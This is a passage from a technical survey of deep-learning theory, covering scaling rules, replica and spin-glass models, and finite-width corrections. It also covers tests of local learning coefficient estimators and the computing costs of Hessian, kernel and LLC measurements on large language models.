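Most parameters of a deep network are in square matrices between wide layers. Yang and Hu add such a matrix, W, to the example above. The input x now gives hidden values h = Ux and then g = Wh, and the output is f = Vg. In a standard setup, the entries of U start with size about 1 and those of W and V with size about 1/√N, so all the hidden values and the output are of order 1.

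Consider one step that changes only W, with learning rate η, and let e be the slope of the loss with respect to the output. The slope for the entry Wᵢⱼ is e·Vᵢ·hⱼ. The step therefore changes gᵢ by

−η · e · Vᵢ · (sum of hⱼ²),

and the sum is about N. The output changes by

−η · e · (sum of Vᵢ²) · (sum of hⱼ²),

which is about η·e·N in size, because the first sum is about 1. Unless η shrinks like 1/N, the output explodes as the network gets wider. But if η does shrink like 1/N, then gᵢ changes only by about 1/√N. The standard setup is therefore lazy at large width.

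Starting the entries of V at size 1/N fixes this. The sum of Vᵢ² is then about 1/N, so with a constant η both gᵢ and the output change by order 1. The slope for an entry of U is now about 1/N, so U needs a learning rate proportional to N. The slope for an entry of V is about 1, and N such changes add up in the output, so V needs a learning rate proportional to 1/N. This initialization and these learning rates make up the maximal update parametrization.

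| Weights | Typical initial size | Learning rate, plain gradient descent | Learning rate, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (U) | 1 | grows like N | constant |
| Hidden (W) | 1/√N | constant | shrinks like 1/N |
| Output (V) | 1/N | shrinks like 1/N | shrinks like 1/N |

The last column follows from a similar argument. Adam moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. In the hidden and output layers, N such changes add up, so the learning rate must shrink like 1/N.

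Yang and Hu prove that this is the only stable rule in a broad family of scaling rules that lets every layer change as much as it can. They also prove that any stable rule in the family under which the network learns at all leads to either feature learning or a fixed kernel at infinite width, never both. These results cover fully connected networks with certain smooth activation functions and hold for a fixed number of training steps as the width grows. If they carry over to transformers, the best learning rate under the scaling in the table should stay about the same as a model gets wider.

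### Replica calculations

The kernel theory holds the data fixed as the network grows. Replica calculations instead let the number of examples n and the dimension d of the problem grow together at a fixed ratio. They usually give a curve of average test error against that ratio.

The training examples are random, so physicists try to calculate the average of log Z over all possible training sets, where Z is the sum of the Boltzmann weights of all parameter settings. This average is hard to calculate directly, so they use the fact that log Z is the limit of (Z^r − 1)/r as r goes to zero. For a whole number r, Z^r describes r copies, or replicas, of the network with the same training set. The average of Z^r is easier to calculate and depends on a few overlaps, which measure how similar the copies are to one another and to the rule that generated the data. Physicists then extend the formula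 from whole numbers to r = 0. This extension isn't guaranteed to be valid, but mathematicians have since confirmed many of the results by other methods.

Linear regression is a simple example. Suppose a linear model with d parameters fits n examples with random inputs and noisy labels, using the solution with the smallest norm if there are many. In the limit where n and d grow with their ratio fixed, label noise increases the test error by the noise variance times d/(n − d) when d < n, and by the noise variance times n/(d − n) when d > n.

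| Parameters per example, d/n | Extra test error, in units of the noise variance |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 |
| 1.1 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 |

In double descent, a model's test error peaks when the model is just large enough to fit every training example exactly, then falls again as the model grows. Huang and Deng note that physicists found the essential structure of this effect in simple networks in the 1980s, before deep-learning researchers made it famous. The theory is rigorous for linear regression and kernel methods, but they say that a complete account for nonlinear deep networks "remains elusive".

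Physicists have also solved some nonlinear networks, usually with random Gaussian inputs and a target that depends on only a few directions in the input. Simon and colleagues value these models as examples of real feature learning, but say that each captures only part of it and that nobody has unified them. Text is far from Gaussian and its dimension is unclear, so it is hard to say what n/d is for a language model.

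### Random models of the loss surface

Another approach replaces the loss with a random function of many variables. This function is usually the energy of a spin glass, a magnet in which some pairs of atoms, chosen at random, have lower energy when they point the same way and others when they point opposite ways. Theorists then count the points where the function's slope is zero and sort them into minima and saddles.

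A rough argument treats the sign of each of the d curvatures at such a point as an independent coin toss. The probability that all of them are positive, making the point a minimum, is then 2^(−d), which is about one in a thousand for ten parameters and negligible for a million. In the full calculation, which accounts for curvatures tending to be positive where the loss is low, saddles dominate at high loss and poor local minima become exponentially rare as d grows. This would explain why gradient descent so seldom gets stuck.

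The weak point of the spin-glass model is its assumption that the variables are random and independent. It also requires a particular kind of redundancy among the weights. In a real network, the loss comes from structured data, and the many paths from input to output share weights. Huang and Deng write that the model's assumptions "remain unverified for practical architectures". Proofs for deep linear networks reach a similar conclusion without assuming a random loss surface, but they apply only to squared error, not to the logarithmic loss that developers use for language models.

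Random-matrix theory is narrower and predicts the spread of curvatures at one point. If the Hessian behaved like the covariance matrix of independent random data, its eigenvalues would follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, apart from a few large outliers that carry information about the task. Measured spectra do have outliers, but the distribution of the remaining eigenvalues has heavier tails than the law predicts.

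### Corrections for finite width

To account for the finite width of real networks, theorists can add corrections to the infinite-width theory in powers of 1/N, where N is the width. Sometimes the first correction is accurate even for narrow networks. Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025), in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, calculated this correction for the statistics of the neural tangent kernel and found that the results agreed with randomly sampled networks at widths of about 20 and above.

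How wide is wide enough depends on the depth D. In a deep linear network with random weights, each layer multiplies the squared length of the signal by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 2/N. After D layers the mean is still 1, but the mean square is

(1 + 2/N)^D ≈ exp(2D/N).

Widening the network makes each factor less random, while deepening it multiplies more factors together. Only the ratio D/N matters in the end.

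*Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Hanin and Nica, 2019) proves a similar law for fully connected ReLU networks. The ratio of the kernel's mean square to its squared mean grows like exp(5D/N). If depth D and width N grow in proportion, the kernel stays random however large the network becomes, and it can change during training. *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* (Hanin, 2022) extends the analysis to other activation functions and finds that corrections of order 1/N^k often grow like D^k, so the effective expansion parameter is D/N.

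Roberts, Yaida and Hanin (2021) conclude in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* that the infinite-width theory is adequate when a network's ratio of depth to width is near zero. They say the first correction to that theory describes the trained network well when the ratio is small but positive. When the ratio is far above one, they say, results vary so much between random initializations that no simple description works.

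| Model | Layers | Width | Depth/width | Spread of squared signal length, linear formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) | 12 | 768 | 0.0156 | 18% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 96 | 12,288 | 0.0078 | 13% |

GPT-3's depth-to-width ratio is half that of GPT-2 small. This decrease is one of the few reasons to expect a theory to become more accurate as models grow. But it is modest, given that GPT-3 has about 1,400 times as many parameters, and it happened only because OpenAI chose to increase width by a larger factor than depth.

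The percentages are only illustrative, because they describe random fully connected networks before training. Each layer of a transformer contains several matrices and an attention step. Transformers also have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and, according to *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, let the approximation work at larger ratios. Under lazy scaling, a smaller ratio makes the approximation more accurate but also weakens feature learning, which is one of the corrections that shrink. Under the maximal update parametrization, features change during training even at infinite width, so a wider network can come closer to its limit without becoming lazy.

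Architecture can have a much larger effect on when the infinite-width theory fails. *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* (Seleznova, 2026) studies linear recurrent networks, which apply the same random matrix at every step along a sequence. The repetition reinforces the matrix's strongest directions, and at width N the theory fails after about √N steps instead of about N layers. At width 10,000, the paper's exact formula gives an average signal energy of 1.04 after 100 steps, 1.8 after 200 and 10 after 300, while the infinite-width theory predicts 1 throughout. Some newer sequence models intended for inputs much longer than 300 steps use linear recurrences.

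### Different limits for one training run

| Theory | Goes to infinity | Stays fixed | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular learning theory | examples | the network | free energy of competing solutions |
| Neural tangent kernel | width | examples, depth, training steps | the trained function, with fixed features |
| Mean-field and dynamical mean-field theory | width | depth, training steps | the evolution of features |
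| Replica calculations | examples and dimension | their ratio | average test error |
| Spin-glass and random-matrix models | number of variables | the law that generates the random surface or matrix | counts of minima and saddles, spread of curvatures |

A real training run does not clearly belong in any row. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter, which is far from unlimited data for a fixed network. The run was even further from unlimited width for fixed data, since it used about 24 million tokens per unit of width. Developers of larger models usually increase data, width and depth together.

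When a theory combines limits, its result can depend on how the quantities grow relative to one another. For example, the formula (1 + 2/N)^D, where N is width and D is depth, has three correct limits that describe different networks. It approaches 1 if width goes to infinity first, grows without bound if depth goes first, and approaches about 7.4 if both go to infinity while staying equal.

The same problem arises for depth in transformers. A very deep network with residual connections stays stable if each layer's contribution shrinks with the depth D as 1/D or 1/√D. The signal changes smoothly from layer to layer under the first rule and wanders randomly under the second. Simon and colleagues report that transformers trained under the two rules reach qualitatively different solutions, and that it is not yet clear which limit matters more. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural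 Networks* (2025) describes the theory of feature learning as less complete for depth than for width. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026) comes closest to real architectures by taking the depth, the number of attention heads and the length of the text to infinity together.

The training procedures also differ. Many derivations use plain gradient descent with infinitely small steps or a constant learning rate. Developers of language models typically use Adam or a variant of it, and they raise the learning rate at the start and lower it later. Some theories can account for these differences. The maximal update rule has a version for Adam, and a step-by-step theory can follow a changing learning rate. An equilibrium theory is harder to adapt, because changing the learning rate changes the temperature, and the parameters may never settle before it changes again. Huang and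 Deng say that the usual formula for this temperature, the learning rate divided by the batch size, also leaves out momentum (the averaging of recent gradients that Adam uses) and fails for large batches.

Training time is the easiest of these mismatches to overlook. Yang and Hu's theorems guarantee that a wide enough network stays close to its infinite-width limit for any fixed number of steps. They do not establish how much wider the network must be if training lasts ten times as long, and small errors can build up over hundreds of thousands of steps.

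## Tests against known answers, up to 100 million parameters

Researchers can check an infinite-width theory by training wider and wider networks and comparing the results with the predicted limit. An estimate of the local learning coefficient (LLC) is harder to check, because the sampler returns a number for almost any network and only an exact calculation can establish whether that number is right.

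### Why exact answers are rare

To calculate an LLC exactly, mathematicians look for coordinates in which the excess loss K becomes a product of powers, a procedure they call resolution of singularities. For K = u² + v⁴, the substitution u = r²s, v = r gives

K = r⁴ · (1 + s²).

The factor 1 + s² is never zero, so only r⁴ matters. The substitution also multiplies areas by r². The LLC is the power of r in the area factor plus 1, divided by the power of r in K. This gives (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4, the same exponent as the volume calculation. If several coordinates appear in the product, each has its own ratio, and the LLC is the smallest.

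Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that suitable coordinates always exist, but finding them is usually impractical. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) present the first algorithm that calculates the exact LLC for any polynomial K in two variables (*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*). They applied it to small networks that reuse the same two weights in every layer and found that adding layers can lower the LLC.

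For larger models, mathematicians have had to work out LLCs one family at a time. These families include mixture models, some networks with one hidden layer, and restricted Boltzmann machines (an early type of neural network). In 2024 Miki Aoyagi worked out the LLCs of deep linear networks of any depth, and almost all large-scale tests of the estimator rely on that result.

### Deep linear networks

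Extra layers give a deep linear network more parameters but don't let it compute anything new. Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among parameter settings that fit the target perfectly. The table shows the formula's values for networks of width 100 whose target depends on only 50 independent combinations of the 100 inputs.

| Layers | Parameters | Half the parameter count | Lowest LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
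| 1 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 4,687.5 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 4,437.5 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 4,387.5 |

In the last row, an estimator that merely counted parameters would be wrong by a factor of more than 100.

Early tests of the sampling estimator had recovered known values only in models with two parameters. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, extended the tests to deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. They chose the number of layers, the width of each layer and the matrix entries at random. Half the time, they also reduced a matrix to a random lower rank. They used the resulting network to generate the training data and started the sampler from its parameters. The estimates were close to Aoyagi's values across several orders of magnitude in network size, and they stayed close when the sampler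 started from a solution found by ordinary training. Lau and colleagues also report accurate estimates for deep linear networks up to this size.

Furman and Lau point out a flaw in the comparison. They estimated the LLC at a randomly chosen solution, but Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest value over all solutions. They expected the two values to be close but did not know that they were. If the true value at a chosen solution was higher than the formula's, an estimate that was too low could have appeared accurate.

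Furman and Lau also compared SGLD, which calculates each step from a small batch of examples, with a slower method that uses the whole dataset and rejects some steps to correct the error caused by finite step size. On a nonlinear network with about 800 weights, the two methods agreed almost exactly for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. This suggests that small batches reduce accuracy very little, at least in a network of that size.

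Another check used a symmetry of ReLU networks. Dividing one layer's weights and biases by a positive number and multiplying the next layer's weights by the same number leaves both the output and the true LLC unchanged. Furman and Lau varied this number over eight orders of magnitude, and the estimates stayed constant within statistical error. But they had to set the sampler's step sizes by hand to match the rescaling. In an ordinary trained network, nobody knows the right scales in advance, so the sampler has to estimate them as it runs.

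### A benchmark with exact local values

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, removed the flaw in the earlier comparison by constructing solutions whose own LLC they could calculate. They used special solutions, which are the most degenerate and have an LLC equal to Aoyagi's minimum, and generic solutions, which can lie anywhere in the set of perfect solutions and are usually less degenerate. In both cases they started from simple matrices of zeros and ones, then applied random changes of basis between the layers, which make the matrices look more realistic without changing the LLC.

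Within each network, all layers had the same width. The size-class names give only the order of magnitude, as the last column shows.

| Class | Layers | Width | Parameters these ranges allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, about 10K | 2–5 | 5–50 | 50 to 12,500 |
| Special, 100K | 2–10 | 50–500 | 5,000 to 2.5 million |
| Special, 1M | 2–20 | 100–1,000 | 20,000 to 20 million |
| Special, 10M | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 0.5 to 80 million |
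| Special, 100M | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 0.5 to 360 million |

Tests on generic solutions stop near 10,000 parameters because finding the exact answer takes too much computation. The calculation starts from a table of the ranks of all products of neighbouring matrices. A program must then find every maximal table of ranks compatible with it by solving a series of integer optimization problems. Each problem remains manageable, but the number of such tables grows so quickly with depth and width that the search becomes infeasible.

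The benchmark compares five samplers. The simplest is SGLD, whose update is

new w = w − (s/2) · [t × slope of L + g × (w − w*)] + √s × random noise,

where s is the step size, t = nβ and g is the localization strength. RMSProp-SGLD divides each parameter's step by a running average of the size of its gradients, and Adam-SGLD also uses past gradients to adjust the direction. The other two, SGHMC and SGNHT, give the parameters momentum, like a ball rolling over the loss surface. SGNHT also adjusts the friction to keep the temperature steady. Each run took 50,000 steps, and Hitchcock and Hoogland discarded the first 90% of them.

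For special solutions, every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size. But at the step sizes where plain SGLD was accurate on average, a significant fraction of its runs diverged. RMSProp-SGLD and Adam-SGLD were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their errors varied less from network to network. They also ranked networks by LLC more accurately, and in many applications the ranking matters more than the absolute value. Hitchcock and Hoogland plot the errors but give no single error percentage for any sampler.

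The advantage of rescaled steps probably comes from the wide range of curvatures. Ignoring the noise and the spring, an SGLD step along a direction with curvature m multiplies the distance from the solution by 1 − stm/2. The distance grows without limit if stm is above 4, so st must stay below 0.004 if the largest curvature is 1,000. Even at that limit, the sampler needs about 500,000 steps to settle along a direction with curvature 0.001, which is ten times the length of a benchmark run. RMSProp reduces the problem by taking smaller steps for parameters with large gradients and larger steps for the others.

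RMSProp-SGLD also makes a bad step size easy to notice. Just above the usable range, its estimates jump to orders of magnitude above the largest possible LLC, which is half the parameter count. Adam-SGLD gets worse gradually, without an obvious sign in the loss. Hitchcock and Hoogland saw a similar advantage for RMSProp-SGLD over plain SGLD in a four-layer transformer with attention but no feed-forward blocks. RMSProp-SGLD gave consistent LLC curves over training, while SGLD could return plausible but wrong values without warning. They had no exact values for the transformer, so this comparison tests stability, not accuracy.

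The ranking of the samplers changes with network size and the kind of solution. In the smallest networks, SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall. The adaptive samplers, RMSProp-SGLD and Adam-SGLD, systematically overestimated the LLC at generic solutions in these networks, and Hitchcock and Hoogland cannot explain why. Plain SGLD was accurate at generic solutions but underestimated the LLC at special ones. The adaptive samplers were only slightly better at 100,000 parameters and clearly better at 1 million and 10 million. They still did best at 100 million, but by a smaller margin than at 10 million. These results are little help in predicting which sampler would do best at a billion parameters, or whether it would overestimate or underestimate the LLC.

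### Why no theorem guarantees the sampling

With infinitely small steps and exact gradients, Langevin sampling has the right distribution as its equilibrium. Real steps are finite, and they can overshoot. Suppose the loss is u⁴ and st is 0.01. Without the noise and the spring, the update is

new u = u − 0.02 · u³.

Starting from u = 9, the next value is −5.6, which is closer to the minimum. Starting from u = 11, the next values are −15.6, 61 and −4,400, and the sampler never returns. With a loss of u², the same settings multiply u by 0.99 at any distance from the minimum, so the sampler can't diverge like this. With u⁴, it diverges whenever u is far enough from the minimum. A smaller step size increases that distance, but the noise has no upper limit, so a long enough run will eventually reach it.

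Hitchcock and Hoogland review proofs that the full-gradient version of SGLD diverges whenever the slope grows faster than linearly with distance, as it does for any loss that grows faster than quadratically. Existing proofs that SGLD converges avoid this problem by assuming that the slope changes at a bounded rate throughout parameter space, or that its growth is limited in a similar way. Hitchcock and Hoogland then prove that the squared-error loss of a deep linear network with D layers is a polynomial of degree 2D. The network with output a·b·x has two layers, and its loss (ab − 1)² has degree 4. The assumptions in the convergence proofs therefore fail for every deep linear network with at least two layers, which are the ones with degenerate solutions.

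The spring's pull grows only in proportion to distance, so it doesn't solve the problem. Confining the sampler to a bounded region might make a proof possible, but the benchmark's experiments didn't confine it. The theory therefore doesn't explain why most runs with well-chosen steps stay near the solution and give accurate estimates. Hitchcock and Hoogland call this an open problem. They think the usual assumptions are unlikely to hold for other degenerate models, but their proof covers only deep linear networks.

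### From deep linear networks to language models

The benchmark shows that LLC estimates can be accurate in a network with around 100 million parameters. If they fail in a transformer of that size, parameter count alone is probably not the reason. However, deep linear networks have no nonlinearities or attention. The data are also synthetic, and the model can reproduce their source exactly, which is not true of human text.

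Deep linear networks also have only a limited kind of degeneracy, in which the LLC is always half the codimension of the set of perfect solutions. The codimension is the number of independent directions that lead away from the set. In other models, half the codimension is only an upper bound on the LLC. With a loss of u⁴, for example, one direction leads away from the minimum, so the bound is 1/2, but the LLC is 1/4. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether a sampler can estimate the LLC accurately when it falls below the bound.

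The benchmark's sampler settings also differ greatly from those researchers use on language models. With a million examples and β = 1/log n, t is about 72,000. The localization strength g is 1, so the curvature threshold g/t is about 0.000014. The settings that Urdshals and colleagues used for Pythia give a threshold of 10, about 700,000 times as high. Good results at the benchmark's settings are therefore not direct evidence that estimates at the Pythia settings are close to the true LLC.

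Lau and colleagues also applied the estimator to ResNet-18, a nonlinear image network, and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum led to lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy. One would expect this if those settings favour simpler solutions, but nobody knows the true LLC of ResNet-18, so the estimates could be wrong by a large factor and still show the same pattern.

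### Toy models

Researchers can also check estimates against theory for a few small models outside the deep linear benchmark. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested several. One was a product of two matrices with 100 inputs and outputs and rank r, for which theory gives an LLC of 100r − 0.5r². A curve fitted to the estimates had the terms 87.3r − 0.43r², which matches the predicted shape, but with coefficients 13% and 14% too small.

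The deviation was much larger for polynomials. A polynomial of degree k has k + 1 coefficients, and different coefficients always give different functions, so the LLC should be about k/2. Lakkapragada fitted polynomials of degree up to 1,000 to 500 data points with inputs between −1 and 1. The estimated LLC rose only in proportion to the logarithm of the degree. Lakkapragada suggests that restricting the inputs makes the model singular, because different polynomials could agree on the restricted range. This explanation cannot be right, because two polynomials that agree on a whole interval are identical.

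Near-flat directions are a more likely explanation. Between −1 and 1, x^100 and x^102 are almost the same function. If one coefficient rises by 1 and the other falls by 1, the mean squared change in the output is only about one millionth. The true LLC counts such a direction in full, but an estimate with a spring barely counts it. Also, 500 data points cannot determine more than 500 coefficients, so at the highest degrees many directions are exactly flat on the training data. The same problem could arise in a large network, where researchers have no exact answer to check the estimate against.

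Lakkapragada also tested whether free energy predicts the timing of grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but does well on new ones only much later. Lakkapragada borrowed a hypothesis from chemistry, that the delay depends exponentially on the difference in free energy between the network's early and late solutions. Of 500 networks trained on modular addition, 168 grokked, and they showed the expected trend only weakly. In a second test, on 60 tiny networks that learn to store more features than they have dimensions, the direction of the trend depended on how Lakkapragada detected the transitions. Neither result is evidence for or against singular learning theory, which doesn't predict this relationship. Even in chemistry, the rate depends on the height of the barrier between two states, which Lakkapragada did not measure.

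Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, derived LLC formulas for a nonlinear network that learns addition modulo p. It has one hidden layer of K neurons, each of which squares its input. For a typical solution that has learned useful features, they obtain

LLC = K(3p − 1)/2.

The estimates rose linearly with both K and p, as the formula predicts. But this is a weak test, because an estimator proportional to the number of parameters would also have passed. The network has 3pK parameters, and the formula gives almost half that number. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, the formula gives 80,896 and half the parameter count is 81,408.

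Cullen and colleagues describe grokking as a move from a memorizing solution with a higher LLC to a generalizing one with a lower LLC. Their measurements fit that description: averaged over 100 runs, the estimated LLC rose to a peak and then fell while accuracy on new examples improved. Their formulas, however, give the opposite order. For the same network, the memorizing solution has an LLC between about 2,800 and 27,100, well below the generalizing solution's 80,896. Part of the reason is that the memorizing formula leaves out most of the parameters by treating the first layer's weights as fixed. Cullen and colleagues also note that a trained network may use fewer distinct neurons than it has, which would lower the generalizing value. The network would have to use only about a third of its neurons for that value to fall below 27,100.

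They did not compare the absolute values with their formulas, because the estimates depend too strongly on the sampler. When they varied only the localization strength and the step size on one trained network, the estimates changed by orders of magnitude. The relationship with localization strength was log-linear at each of several step sizes. Some dependence on localization strength is expected even with perfect sampling, because stronger localization keeps more of the weakly curved directions from contributing to the estimate. Cullen and colleagues conclude that estimates are comparable only if these settings stay the same. Keeping them the same across model sizes is difficult, because a sampler that works well at one size may need different settings at another. Even in the deep linear tests, Furman and Lau chose the step size, localization strength and number of steps separately for each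 range of network sizes.

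## Computing cost and access as models grow

The full Hessian of a model with 100 million parameters, the size at which the exact checks stop, has 10^16 entries and would fill 40 petabytes at 4 bytes per entry. A trillion-parameter model's Hessian would be 100 million times larger. Nobody stores a matrix of this size, so researchers compute the Hessian's product with one vector at a time.

### Hessian-vector products and the Lanczos method

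The Hessian H times a direction v gives the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters w move along v. A program can therefore find the product without H, by computing the gradient a little way forwards and a little way backwards:

Hv ≈ [gradient at (w + εv) − gradient at (w − εv)] / 2ε.

In the two-parameter network at (1, 1), let v be (1, 0) and ε be 0.01. The gradients at (1.01, 1) and (0.99, 1) are (0.02, 0.0202) and (−0.02, −0.0198). Their difference divided by 2ε, or 0.02, is (2, 2), the first column of the Hessian. At any model size, a Hessian-vector product takes about as much compute as two gradient evaluations on the same data.

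The Lanczos method turns such products into eigenvalues:

1. Choose a random direction q₁ of length 1 and compute Hq₁.
2. Record how much of the result lies along q₁, and subtract that part.
3. Record the length of the remainder, and rescale it to length 1 to get q₂.
4. Repeat with q₂, now also subtracting the part along q₁, and so on.

After m steps, the recorded numbers form a small m × m matrix whose eigenvalues approximate those of H. The largest and smallest are approximated best. Thirty-two steps are too few to compute billions of eigenvalues individually, but averaging over several random starts gives a rough histogram of them all.

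Ji and colleagues used four starts of 32 steps each, so each spectrum took 128 products, or about 256 gradient evaluations. They computed spectra for 144 components of Pythia-1B at 154 checkpoints, which took 2.8 million products on 16,384 tokens each. If every product had required two full gradient passes, the total would have been about 31% of the arithmetic used to train the model. The true share is lower because the layers below a component need computing only once.

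Memory was the harder problem for larger models. According to *HessFormer* (2025), one Hessian-vector product for a model with 10 to 100 billion parameters exceeds a single GPU's memory, and the software that splits models across GPUs blocks the usual way of differentiating twice. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, avoided this problem with the two-gradient formula, which each GPU can apply to its own share of the parameters. A product for a 32-billion-parameter model took 9.4 seconds on 8 GPUs and 5.2 seconds on 16. On 8 GPUs, 128 products take 20 minutes. The rest of the Lanczos method added only 1–2%.

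Ji and colleagues report spectra for models of up to 100 billion parameters. They describe the method as suitable for trillion-parameter models but report no spectra at that size. Rounding errors make the directions q less perpendicular to one another, and the method then returns false duplicate eigenvalues. Ji and colleagues prevented this by keeping all 32 directions and correcting each new one against them. The memory this takes grows with the model and would reach 128 terabytes for a trillion parameters at 4 bytes per number. Correcting against only the most recent few directions takes less memory but gives less protection against duplicates.

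### The neural tangent kernel matrix

The neural tangent kernel compares every output at one input with every output at another, so N inputs and O outputs give a matrix with N × O rows and N × O columns. This matrix can be manageable when the network has one output. *TorchNTK* (2022) gives the example of a network with 100,000 parameters evaluated on 60,000 inputs, where the gradients needed to build the kernel take 24 gigabytes and the kernel itself takes 14.

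A language model has one output for every entry in its vocabulary, or 50,304 outputs for Pythia-1B. At a single position, the kernel has 2.5 billion entries. Over a context of 2,048 positions, it has about 10^16, as many as the Hessian of a 100-million-parameter network.

Filling in the entries also takes a lot of computation. Novak, Sohl-Dickstein and Schoenholz (2022) calculate in *Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel* that the standard method needs about N²O²P multiplications for N inputs, O outputs and P parameters. With the same vocabulary size and 6.9 billion parameters, that is about 1.7 × 10^19 for one position. They avoid this step by multiplying the kernel by one vector at a time, as with the Hessian. This reduces the computation for one position roughly ten-thousandfold, but the computation still grows with the square of the number of inputs.

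*A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) describes an approximation that shrinks the kernel matrix by a factor of O², where O is the number of network outputs. The matrix for 2,048 positions would then take 17 megabytes instead of about 42 petabytes. The paper proves that the approximation becomes more accurate as networks get wider, but only for networks with standard random initial weights. The proof doesn't establish how accurate the approximation is for a trained language model.

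### One LLC estimate for Pythia-6.9B

Urdshals and colleagues estimated the LLC of Pythia-6.9B with four sampling chains of 100 steps. Each step used 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the estimate processed

4 × 100 × 32 × 2,048 ≈ 26 million tokens.

Computing a gradient takes about six operations per parameter per token, two for the prediction and four for working backwards through the network. The total is therefore

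6 × 6.9 billion × 26 million ≈ 1.1 × 10^18 operations.

This took about 3.5 hours on one Nvidia H200 GPU, a rate of 86 trillion operations per second.

Training took far more computation than the estimate. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports that Pythia models were trained on 299.89 billion tokens, about 11,000 times as many as the estimate used. The GPU time is roughly consistent with that ratio. *Pythia* (2023) reports that training the 6.9-billion-parameter model took 33,500 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s, an older chip.

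A dense trillion-parameter model, which uses all its parameters for every token, is 145 times larger. At the same efficiency, a single estimate would take about 500 GPU-hours. For comparison, Mistral's two months on 4,000 processors come to nearly 6 million processor-hours.

The 500-hour figure excludes the demands of memory and communication. The sampler has to hold the current weights, the original weights, the gradient and a running average of gradient sizes. At 4 bytes per number, these take 110 gigabytes for Pythia-6.9B, which fits in the H200's 141 gigabytes. For a trillion parameters they take 16 terabytes, so the job needs at least 114 H200s, not counting memory for intermediate results. The GPUs also have to exchange data at every step, which slows them down.

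A mixture-of-experts model needs less arithmetic than a dense model of the same size, but just as much memory. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters per token, so the same calculation gives 53 GPU-hours. But storing four copies of all its parameters would take 45 terabytes of memory, which would require 318 GPUs.

A company that trained such a model could easily supply this much computation, so arithmetic is not the main obstacle to a single estimate, though few academic groups have 114 GPUs to spare. The amount of computation becomes a serious problem when researchers need many estimates or much longer chains.

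### Many settings, checkpoints and components

No rule gives the right step size, temperature and localization strength for a new model, so researchers try several combinations. They then repeat the measurement at different points in training, and often for separate parts of the network. The table multiplies the 500 GPU-hours by 20 settings, which is an invented example, and by typical numbers from published work on smaller models.

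| Measurement on a dense trillion-parameter model | Multiplier | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 1 | 500 |
| 20 combinations of settings | 20 | 10,000 |
| 154 checkpoints | 154 | 77,000 |
| Chains of 50,000 steps instead of 100 | 500 | 250,000 |
| 144 components at 154 checkpoints | 22,176 | 11 million |

Ji and colleagues made 49,588 sampling measurements on Pythia-1B, one for each combination of two versions of the bracket task, 154 checkpoints and 161 choices of which parameters to vary: each of the 144 components, each of the 16 layers, and the whole model. To limit computation, they used only two chains of 160 to 210 steps per measurement, with eight strings of 128 tokens per step. The sweep still processed about 16 billion tokens, around 5% of the number used in training. With the settings that Urdshals and colleagues used for large models, it would have processed 1.3 trillion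 tokens, more than four times the number used in training.

### How long the chains need to be

The 50,000 steps in the table are the chain length in the deep linear benchmark, where Hitchcock and Hoogland could compare the results with exact answers. The chains for Pythia-6.9B were 100 steps long.

For a quadratic loss and plain SGLD, one can work out how far a short chain gets. A chain that starts at the trained weights has reached the fraction

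1 − exp(−s · (tm + g) · k)

of its final variance after k steps, along a direction of curvature m. For Pythia-6.9B, the step size s was 0.000003, and t (nβ) and the localization strength g had the same values as before, 30 and 300.

| Curvature m | Contribution to the estimate after 100 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| 100 | 0.286 | 0.455 |
| 10 | 0.041 | 0.25 |
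| 1 | 0.004 | 0.045 |

After 100 steps, only the steepest directions have settled. On this calculation, 10,000 steps would be enough and take about 350 GPU-hours. The sampler in the study also rescales each parameter's step, which may let some directions settle faster, so the table illustrates the problem but does not correct the published values.

Larger models may need still more steps. The step size that Urdshals and colleagues used fell from 0.001 for Pythia-14M to 0.000003 for Pythia-6.9B. Across their nine model sizes, the number of parameters grew almost 500-fold, but the step size times the number of parameters varied by no more than a factor of five. This is probably because the noise moves every parameter at once, so the same step size takes a larger model further from its starting point.

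If the pattern continued, a trillion-parameter model would need steps about 145 times smaller than Pythia-6.9B's, and so about 145 times as many. Each step would also take 145 times as much computing. The total would rise from 350 GPU-hours to about 7 million, more than Mistral's training run used. This is a long extrapolation from settings chosen by hand, and the pattern could fail to hold with a better sampler. Still, the 500-hour figure depends heavily on 100 steps being enough.

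In 90.5% of the single-component runs on Pythia-1B that Ji and colleagues checked, the average loss was still rising over the last 60 steps, which is direct evidence that the chains had not settled. Averaging only those 60 steps, instead of the whole chain, typically made the estimate 89% larger but hardly changed the ranking of the components, with a median correlation of 0.994. Short chains may therefore be adequate for comparing components even if the absolute numbers are wrong.

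### Repeated training runs

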